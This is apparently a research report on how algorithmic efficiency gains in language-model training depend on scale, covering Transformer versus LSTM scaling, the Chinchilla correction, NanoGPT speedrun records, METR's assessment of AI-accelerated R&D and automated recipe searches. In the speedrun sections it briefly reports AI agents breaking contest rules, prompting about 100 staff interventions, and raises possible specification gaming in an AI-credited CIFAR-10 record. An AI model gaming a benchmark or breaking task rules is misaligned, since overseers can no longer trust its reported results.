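The two Transformers had nearly the same exponent, although the modern one included several years of improvements. Changing the optimizer from plain gradient descent to AdamW also had little effect on the exponent. The LSTM scaled worse. It needed 7.9 times the compute of the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above the floor.

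If C is the Transformer's compute, the early Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so it becomes about 44 times larger between 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs. The modern Transformer's gain over the early one is much closer to scale-invariant. It grows as C^0.045 and becomes about 1.7 times larger over the same range.

### A fitted rule that was wrong

The second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a rule that favored large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small experiments, the omission of embedding parameters (the weights that represent individual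 tokens) from the model size, and a warmup period of constant length at the start of training.

Nothing about the network had to change for developers to benefit. Their runs had followed a fitted regularity outside the range where it worked, and the better recipe came from fitting it again. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain by taking Chinchilla's loss formula as correct and comparing the two ways of dividing the same compute. Their equations give the following results:

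| Training compute (FLOPs) | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule | Gain from changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 9 million parameters, 1.8 billion tokens | 29 million parameters, 0.6 billion tokens | 1.5× |
| 10^19 | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7× |

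The rules agree near 10^19 FLOPs, but the Kaplan rule makes models too small at 10^17 FLOPs and too large at 10^22. The gain depends on scale, but the two curves do not simply have different exponents.

Ho and colleagues used a somewhat different calculation and found gains of 1.75× for models the size of GPT-2 and 4× for the much larger PaLM. They note that PaLM and GPT-3 used fewer than two tokens per parameter, roughly as the Kaplan rule recommends. For many other models, only the developers know which rule they followed, so 3.7× is an estimate of the gain from the correction for a developer who had followed the Kaplan rule.

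### Count and contribution

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the compute they associate with notable models in 2023, and obtained a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Because the gains multiply, they divided the credit using logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, under the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
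| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6× | 12% |

The change from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains. Most of the remaining 2.6× comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose 2× gain is an estimate from the literature that the paper did not test.

Most of the innovations were incremental and left the trend intact, but two exceptions produced most of the gain. The first result supports the view that a newly found improvement will probably be ordinary. The second supports a weaker version of the selection argument, in which the few largest improvements are disproportionately exceptions. This resembles the mixture model, where structural changes were rare among small gains and common among large ones. However, eight or so innovations are too few to estimate a rate, and people had already adopted all of them, so they can't be used to estimate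 how often a structural change fails.

The number of exceptions is also open to dispute. Forethought describes many past improvements in pretraining as scale-dependent, whereas Gundlach and colleagues identify two and did not run separate scaling experiments for every component. The count also depends on how finely a study divides the innovations. The Transformer combined several design choices, and a study that treated them separately would count more exceptions, each contributing less.

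Scaling remained predictable after both exceptions. Transformers departed from the trend fitted to LSTMs, but their own results closely followed a power law, with an R² (the share of variation explained by the fit) of 0.998 or higher. The Chinchilla correction replaced one rule for dividing compute with another. The old fits would have given developers poor forecasts, but they could plan larger runs again after fitting new curves.

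Whether efficiency keeps improving depends on the recipe used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. A search that starts from a modern Transformer can't repeat the gain from replacing LSTMs. To match it, the search would have to find another recipe with a better scaling exponent.

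### How far to trust the decomposition

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 40 tokens per parameter took about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the projection to 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, extrapolates by a factor of about 65,000 in compute. The LSTM extrapolation is even longer, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs to match the early Transformer at that scale, more than 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

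Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such large differences in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. They report that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case. The 352× figure is therefore very uncertain, but the finding that most of the progress came from a few changes is more robust.

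The size of the gain also depends on which recipe's compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain with the old recipe's compute fixed, but their total for 2023 matches the fitted curves only if 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs is the Transformer's compute. If that were the LSTM's compute instead, the same curves would put the combined gain from the new architecture and the Chinchilla rule at about 230×, compared with the reported 1,309×. The two changes would still account for about 85 percent of the total gain on a log scale.

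A weak LSTM baseline could undermine the conclusion more, because it could produce the difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM and tuned its learning rate at each size, but left most other settings fixed. During training, errors passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, whereas the Transformers could use 128. They found that adding a second layer made the LSTM worse and that removing dropout, a regularization method, made it better. They acknowledge that well-chosen settings at every size could narrow the gap or change its slope. Developers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers, and few people have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so part of the 352× may come from poorer tuning of the LSTM. However, short passages may understate the Transformer's advantage, since Transformers tend to make better use of long contexts.

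Some outside evidence supports a large difference between Transformers and LSTMs. An earlier study of speech models also found steeper scaling for Transformers. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model with 61× less compute, close to the 77× that Gundlach and colleagues project for 2017 compute budgets. Ho and colleagues estimated only 7.2× from their own data, with an interval of 3.3× to 45.7×, but their equation assumed that Transformers reduce loss by a fixed percentage, so it could barely capture an advantage that grows with scale. If the exponents still differ after better tuning, the difference is a counterexample to Liu and Gore's hypothesis that changing the architecture changes only the coefficient.

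Gundlach and colleagues' largest omission is data. They trained every model on the same collection of web text, so they couldn't measure gains from choosing better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 on datasets from 2019 to 2025. They write that a naive interpretation of their result is that better data engineering explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, has also reconsidered what the measured gains represent. Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that much of the gain may come from a handful of scale-dependent changes and that most software progress might be improvement in data. The 88 percent share therefore applies only to the changes that Gundlach and colleagues included.

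### What small experiments can miss

A scale-dependent improvement can look ordinary in a small model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to recognize the most important changes without using a lot of compute, and that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of these changes as well as their use. An automated search that tests each candidate for only a few minutes has the same problem.

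The two historical changes would have fared differently in such a search. The Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scales in the study, so a search using short experiments would have kept it. But those experiments would not have shown that the gain could reach hundreds of times. Changing from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule would have shown almost no benefit at 10^19 FLOPs, where the two rules nearly coincide. A search at 10^17 FLOPs, roughly what a five-minute run on one modern graphics processor uses, would have found a real gain by making the model larger than the Kaplan rule recommends, but for a run at 10^22 FLOPs the model should be smaller than that rule recommends.

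Testing a candidate at several sizes would help, but a small difference in exponents is hard to see over a short range. The two Transformer fits imply a gain that grows as C^0.045, which is only about 11 percent for a tenfold increase in compute. A researcher would need precise measurements to tell this from noise or imperfect tuning. The LSTM comparison was easier because its gain roughly doubled with the same increase in compute.

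Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate strong scale dependence with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T)·T

T is training compute and A is now the quality of the available algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability can't rise without more compute.

Another possible explanation for the historical pattern is that developers found methods that work best at large scale because their compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that incentives and available resources influence which technologies people develop. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of about 1.5× progress per year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier fit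 this explanation, but they would also fit if large-scale methods were simply easier to find. A better test would compare groups with fixed budgets to groups with growing budgets over several years.

If Cunningham and colleagues are right, an AI system trying to improve itself with fixed compute might become good at making small training runs more efficient, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It could still progress rapidly, but the exceptions it found, unlike the Transformer, would tend to favor small runs.

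## Progress records from public competitions and AI laboratories

Public speed contests keep the hardware and the target fixed, so their results show which methods win when people and AI agents compete to improve small training runs. The best-documented contest for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The reproduction took 45 minutes to train.

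### The NanoGPT speedrun

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* is a copy of the contest's documentation from early 2025. Under the rules, contestants may change almost anything except the streams of training and validation text. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that the mean loss is at most 3.28. A single lucky run therefore can't set a record, but someone who tries many variants may still submit a set of runs that passes by chance.

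By early 2025 the record was about 3 minutes, and training took 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Time had fallen by a factor of 15 and tokens by a factor of 13.7, so the processors handled only about 10 percent more tokens per second than at the start. Most of the speedup therefore came from using less compute, which fell from about 7 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^17 FLOPs by the approximation C ≈ 6ND.

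METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the contest in April 2026. By then 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. With help from an AI coding assistant, METR sorted the records by how original the main idea was:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
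| Deep | A novel idea, or an unexpected use of one from another area | Extra inputs computed from pairs of tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch |

Contestants build on the previous record, so the speedups multiply. The times on Ecosyste.ms give these factors for some of the early records:

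| Record | Main change | Time in minutes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43× |
| 3 | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26× |
| 5 | Several changes to the architecture and initial weights | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47× |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.09× |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43× |

The first two factors multiply to 1.81×, which is 45 divided by 24.9. Each factor measures the benefit of adding a change to the code that existed that day. The factors therefore multiply exactly to the total, unlike the separately measured gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. However, the gain attributed to each idea depends on the changes made before it.

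METR found that shallow and moderate ideas together gave about 21×, which leaves only about 1.5× for the deep ideas and the breakthrough. On a log scale, shallow and moderate ideas supplied nearly 90 percent of the total 31× gain. METR also sorted the records by origin. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of earlier work gave 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6×.

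Much of this progress came from adopting techniques that people already used elsewhere. The first 20 improvements, up to January 2025, gave a 15× gain, while the next 56 gave only about 2.1×, or 1.3 percent each on average. Inventions became more common, rising from one of the first 20 records (Muon) to a third of the later ones. This supports the premise that beating a well-tuned recipe takes unfamiliar ideas, although most of those ideas brought small gains.

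The originality of a method does not show whether its gain depends on scale. The Chinchilla correction used an ordinary curve-fitting method, but its gain changed with compute. In the tests that Chen and colleagues cite, the gain from Muon, a new method, was about the same at every scale. The 21× figure is not evidence about scaling exponents, because every contestant trained a small model to the same loss.

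### Records credited to AI

Four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow to moderate. Two of the systems, Locus and Aster, made low-level code faster. Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation, and Aster improved how the processors read memory. Doing the same arithmetic faster has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, so neither change could be an exception to a scaling law. Hiverge's system improved how the processors share work and adjusted connections that skip some layers.

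The remaining record came from Station, which raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. Station also found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. Automated search can find real gains like this without finding a new principle.

METR cautions against concluding from four records that AI agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records looked much the same. Nobody disclosed how many attempts the agents made, how much computing they used, or how closely people directed them. When the AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on the speedrun, its staff intervened about 100 times, in some cases because the agents had broken the rules. At one point, the human record overtook the agents' results.

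AI systems have continued to set records. According to Wang (2026), the AI company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026, bringing the total speedup to about 35×. The 3 percent gain was more than twice the average for records after January 2025, but much smaller than the early gains.

### What the records leave out

A list of records contains only successes, which METR calls survivorship bias, so no one can use the list to estimate how often structural changes fail. In the mixture model, that failure rate largely determined whether strict selection would favor unusual recipes.

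djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, gives a rare account of the failures behind one record. With two classmates, djdumpling tried a couple of dozen changes, many from recent papers or suggestions by language models. A single run was enough to reject about a third of them, and most of the rest also failed. One change to the activation function made training diverge at every setting the group tried. Another change made each step cheaper, but the code needed recompiling every time the sequence length changed, which took longer than the change saved.

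The failed optimizers are the most informative here. Several keep running averages that take more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but a whole training run lasted only about 1,450. One average effectively spanned tens of thousands of steps. Such an optimizer might win a contest with longer runs, but it fails in the speedrun no matter how useful it is at scale.

The group succeeded with a small addition to the attention layers called exclusive self-attention. Attention mixes information from many tokens, including the token being processed, even though the network already carries that token's information forward. Exclusive self-attention removes this redundant part by replacing the attention output y with y − (y·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is the unit vector along the token's own contribution. Applying the full subtraction in three layers gave a mean loss of 3.2816, which missed the target. The group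 then applied the method in six layers and let each attention head learn how much to subtract, starting from zero.

The final version let the group cut the schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410. At 1,410 steps, the old recipe finished at 3.2832 and the new one at 3.2787, a difference about ten times its standard error. The shorter schedule saved 1.64 seconds on the group's hardware, but the extra calculations added 1.09 seconds. The 2 percent cut in steps therefore reduced the time by only 0.55 seconds, or 0.7 percent.

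djdumpling explains the success by the difference between replacing a component and adding one. A replacement has to beat a component that people have tuned for months. An addition that starts with no effect only has to improve on doing nothing. In terms of the mixture model, replacements have a mean gain well below zero, while additions of this kind may have a mean close to it. A search that made many such additions could therefore accept structural changes more often than the record of failed replacements suggests.

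A winning idea is weaker evidence that an agent can find recipes outside the familiar range if the AI model saw that idea in public code or a paper during training. Starting the agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later versions of the code, but METR notes that indirect exposure through papers is harder to rule out.

The small scale is a more serious limitation. The contest's training runs use about 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, less than 1/20,000 of the compute used for the notable 2023 models in Gundlach and colleagues' projection. The contest's documentation states that some winning methods are unlikely to scale, particularly ones that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the output scores.

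In an early test at 1.5 billion parameters, a scaled-up version of the October 2024 recipe matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, for $233. Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the contest's recipes from the same day were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. The advantage may have shrunk with size, but the two comparisons used different measures and baselines, so they can't establish a trend.

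### Muon's path to large models

Muon is the contest's most influential product. Keller Jordan, who oversees the speedrun, and Jeremy Bernstein introduced it there in October 2024. Most weights in a Transformer belong to matrices, and the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the loss, is also a matrix. Muon averages this gradient over recent steps to give a matrix G. Any such matrix can be written as

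G = U·S·V^T

where U and V contain directions and S contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along each direction. Muon updates the weights with an approximation of U·V^T. Every direction then receives an update of similar size, including directions in which the original gradient was weak.

Finding U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies a polynomial five times. The effect on each singular value s is

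s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5

The coefficients quickly bring the singular values to between about 0.68 and 1.13, though never exactly to 1. For example, values of 0.01 and 1 both end up near 0.70. Jordan and colleagues found by experiment that the remaining variation hardly mattered.

Many of these choices came from another speed contest, which uses the CIFAR-10 collection of small images. The iteration itself came from theoretical work by Bernstein and Newhouse on an older optimizer, Shampoo. Muon therefore came partly from trial and error on small models, but its designers also had a theory of what the update did.

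According to the contest's documentation, Muon is about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as Adam, the optimizer it replaced, and takes less than 2 percent more time. METR reports that developers later used Muon in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. This is good evidence that a small contest can produce a method that works at scale. But Muon is well known because it succeeded, so it isn't evidence of how often other contest winners would work at scale.

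Other speedrun methods have spread to small models. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, a program for training small chatbots, originated in the speedrun. With them, Karpathy could train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell 600×, or about 2.5× a year.

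Cheaper and faster hardware accounts for part of that reduction. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach that estimate FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which would compound to only 27× to 41× over seven years. These annual rates are close to the 1.5× that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small models.

### Discovery rates in 2026

If AI agents had produced many more improved training recipes, public records might have started to be broken more often. In August 2026, METR examined seven optimization histories for a change in the pace of progress around January 2026. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that errors probably remain despite its checks.

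| Series | What it measures | Recent progress | Credit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Training time | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 | Training time | A 23% cut in the latest acknowledged record | Latest acknowledged record |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimization program | Annual gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
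| MIPLIB | Best solutions to a library of optimization problems | No rising rate | None stated |
| Stockfish | Chess strength on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One minor speed improvement |
| Matrix multiplication | Proved limit on the growth of computing cost | Exponent down by 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

None of the series showed a clear acceleration. Only NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 involve training neural networks, and progress on both has been irregular. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a plateau near 3 minutes that lasted until July 2025, followed by a fall to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. METR thinks people could conceivably have been using AI without crediting it during the late 2025 improvement. However, the time fell by only 10 percent between METR's March 2026 figure and the June record.

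In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy on one A100 processor. Hiverge's system reduced the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2.0. A later entry, attributed to Fulcrum and the AI model Fable, has a claimed time of 1.828 seconds, but the contest hasn't acknowledged it. METR cautions about specification gaming, which means following a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. METR doesn't consider either gain exceptional by the contest's historical standards, even if taken at face value.

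Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, accelerated sharply. Reports for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and those for cURL, a data transfer program, rose from 9 to 36 by late June. AI-marked reports made up most of the increase in both projects. The acceleration was weaker for more severe vulnerabilities and weakest for those that attackers had exploited.

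AI can therefore accelerate discovery in some fields without a similar change in optimization records. METR suggests this may be because people have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, because current models are better at it, or because some kinds of discovery are easier to count. Secrecy is another possible reason, particularly for training recipes, because companies gain little by publishing a method that reduces their own training costs. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with frontier language-model development, so outside researchers may have weaker tools for this task than the company's own staff.

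### Gains inside AI companies

AI companies occasionally publish individual results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them. In 2025 it found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. According to the company's announcement, which METR quotes, this made one kernel, a low-level routine used to train Gemini, 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

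The overall saving was much smaller than the kernel's speedup because the kernel used little of the training time. If its speed rose by a factor of 1.23, its running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 percent. A 1 percent saving overall then implies that the kernel originally took about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The improvement was valuable because training Gemini is expensive, but the model performed the same calculation with the same loss, so the improvement was not an exception to a scaling law.

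OpenAI reported a larger percentage gain from work by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model launched and monitored training for a speculator, a small model that drafts text for a larger one to check. The speculator increased the efficiency of generating text with an already trained model by more than 15 percent, without changing that model's loss.

The strongest evidence of faster progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

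That interval understates the full uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. After weighing the other evidence, most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

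Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be read more loosely as showing a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Newer, unreleased models made that reading less plausible and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to use more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for that increase. More experimental compute would also let researchers test candidates in larger models.

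AI assistance also seems to have increased the number of experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even with faster coding, researchers still have to wait for training runs to finish.

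### Faster progress and the compute frontier

Doubling the rate of capability growth could require more than doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats capability as depending on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each had been growing 3× a year, so that effective compute grew 9×. Doubling that pace on a log scale means growth of 81× a year. If training compute still grows 3×, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27×, or 3^3, which is three times the previous rate of progress on a log scale. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times if software alone explains the doubling.

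Even such fast progress wouldn't require a change in the scaling exponent. A company that went from finding ten scale-invariant gains of 1.1× a year to finding twenty would raise its total yearly gain from 2.6× to 6.7× without changing the slope of its frontier.

The benchmark index might also rise without any change in the compute frontier for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can improve benchmark scores through later training, better problem-solving methods or more computation when the model answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which spend more computation on a problem before answering. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so that evidence's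 relevance to open-ended work is uncertain.

Readers would need the loss and training compute of old and new recipes at several sizes to tell whether the frontier had shifted or changed slope. METR saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the training compute for each, but the public assessment gives no acceleration figures for separate stages of training.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company found a few large recipe gains or many small ones, or how much of the improvement came from data, architecture, optimizers or reinforcement learning. They also can't tell whether AI agents proposed the successful changes or mainly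 helped people implement and test them.

The effect of scale is also unclear because the public evidence includes no compute-equivalent gains at different model sizes and no comparison between the performance Anthropic predicted for its large runs and the performance it obtained. The number of rejected candidates isn't public either, so the acceleration can't be used to estimate how strongly the company selected its recipes.

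Anthropic said that the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason would apply equally to a recipe with a better scaling exponent and to a collection of ordinary 2 percent savings. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models may already have crossed an early warning threshold in July. This finding also concerns what the models could do and doesn't establish whether their recipes followed the old scaling laws.

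## What automated recipe searches have found

Published automated searches are easier to judge than Anthropic's internal work because their reports describe what the agents changed. Most of the changes the searches kept were new settings, repairs or combinations of known techniques. The main apparent exception is AIRA-Compose, which searched for new architectures and reported steeper scaling curves.

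### Tuning a working program

In March 2026, Karpathy ran an autoresearch agent for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 changes, about 20 of which lowered the validation loss, and their improvements added up. Karpathy then applied these 20 or so changes to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to match GPT-2's benchmark score fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Fortune (2026) notes that the larger model was still fairly small.

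The time fell by 11 percent, a speedup of 1.12×. That averages about 0.6 percent for each of the 20 changes, less than half the average for NanoGPT speedrun records after January 2025.

Some of the changes fixed oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two. The attention layers lacked a scaler, a multiplier that controls how sharply each token focuses on others. The value embeddings, which are extra learned vectors used in attention, had no regularization. Gains from such fixes are part of the tuning gap.

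Garry's List reproduces a progress chart from Karpathy's repository that covers 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. Typical entries are:

| Kept change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Batch halved from 524,000 to 262,000 tokens | More weight updates in five minutes |
| Final decay of the learning rate lengthened from 50 to 70 percent of the run | Slower approach to the final weights |
| Warmup added over the first 5 percent of the run | Gentler start |
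| Nine layers at the same width | Slightly deeper model |
| Learning rate for the output weights doubled | Larger updates to one group of weights |
| Short attention windows cut from half the context to a quarter, then an eighth | Less computation per token |
| Base frequency of the rotary encoding raised from 10,000 to 50,000 | Slower change in the position signal |

All of these adjust parts that the program already had. Several particularly suit a five-minute run. For example, a smaller batch gives noisier updates but more of them, which helps when the run would otherwise end after few updates. The loop would also keep a luckier random seed if the agent could edit the seed.

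The transfer to 24 layers is the best evidence that these gains were more than flukes of one small model. If width doubles with depth and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger model takes about 64 times the compute. But the search measured loss at 12 layers and the retest measured time at 24, so the two results can't show whether the gain grew, shrank or stayed the same. nanochat also accepts changes to its leaderboard recipe only if they are principled enough to work across model depths, a filter that favors scale-invariant gains over gains specific to one size.

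The best settings also depend on the hardware. The New Guard ran the same loop on a smaller graphics processor, where a four-layer model with 11.5 million parameters performed best in five-minute runs, compared with 50.3 million parameters in the standard H100 setup. In the first 33 experiments, the agent kept seven changes, mainly to learning rates and width, and BPB fell by 3.5 percent, from 1.1396 to 1.1001.

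Prime Intellect ran a much larger search but allowed a narrower range of edits. Its agents tried to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, and could change only the optimizer, schedules, initial weights and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of processor time, the best recipe needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. If every step processes the same number of tokens, this is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.02×. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at searching over optimizers, sweeping hyperparameters and combining methods.

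### One loop with three rewards

Ning and colleagues applied the same kind of loop to three tasks and let agents rewrite much more of the program. Each agent specialized in one part of the recipe, such as architecture, data or optimization.

| Task | Reward | Trials | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Lower BPB, with code and model under 16 MB and ten minutes of training on eight H100s | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 → 1.0722 (−0.81%) |
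| NanoChat-D12 | Higher CORE, a combined benchmark score, within a fixed time | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 → 0.2244 (+38.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Shorter training time with at least 96 percent accuracy | 97 | 4 | 26.36 → 25.15 seconds (−4.59%) |

The percentages are weak evidence of which search found the best ideas. The Parameter Golf search started from a public leaderboard entry whose BPB was already 11.7 percent below the official baseline, which left little room for improvement. The first 200 trials lowered BPB by another 0.73 percent, and the next 700 added only 0.08 percentage points to that reduction.

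The final Parameter Golf recipe includes some structural changes, such as a gate that lets each attention head adjust its output. It also compresses the finished model better and adapts the model during evaluation, using text the model has already scored. The 0.81 percent therefore reflects more than training efficiency, and converting it into a compute-equivalent gain would require separating these effects.

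The large NanoChat gain came mainly from extra training after the attention speed-up. The original model used a repeating pattern of three attention layers with short windows and one with a long window. The short windows forced the program to use slow code. An agent gave every layer a long window, so all 12 could use a faster routine. Later agents raised the target number of tokens per parameter from 12 to 130, so the model trained on about 11 times as much text and used about 11 times as much compute.

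The first of these increases in data raised CORE by 0.0334, more than half of the total gain of 0.0626. The last accepted change, an adjustable bias on the model's output scores, added only 0.0003. CORE can be noisy, according to nanochat's documentation, and the starting score came from a single run, so a gain that small is weak evidence of improvement.

The result is useful to anyone limited by time on that hardware. But the original recipe may also have improved greatly with 11 times the tokens, so measuring a compute-equivalent gain would require training it on the same amount of text. Karpathy's agent had made the opposite change, using more short windows. Both choices could be right, because the time a short window takes depends on the code that computes it.

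The CIFAR-10 agents saved time by skipping validation runs used only for logging, shortening the schedule and raising the learning rate. One trial finished in 25.17 seconds but fell short of the required accuracy. A later agent recovered the accuracy with a faster warmup, producing the final recipe.

Ning and colleagues conclude that the agents combined and transferred known techniques, and that none of their proposals was as structurally new as the original Transformer. At least 157 of the 1,197 trials were architecture proposals. The total could be higher because agents assigned to other parts of the recipe sometimes rewrote the program's structure too.

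### Searches for new architectures

Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, asked agents to redesign only one component, linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. The agents started from DeltaNet, a human design, and could consult notes from 100 research papers. Their reward combined loss, benchmark results and another language model's ratings of each design's complexity, efficiency and innovativeness.

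The search ran for 1,773 rounds. It screened candidates in three stages:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 50 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | 3 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 77 | 8 × 10^20 |

At the verification stage, 105 designs beat DeltaNet, and the researchers chose five of them for the final test. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same counts in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, so the two papers appear to describe the same search.

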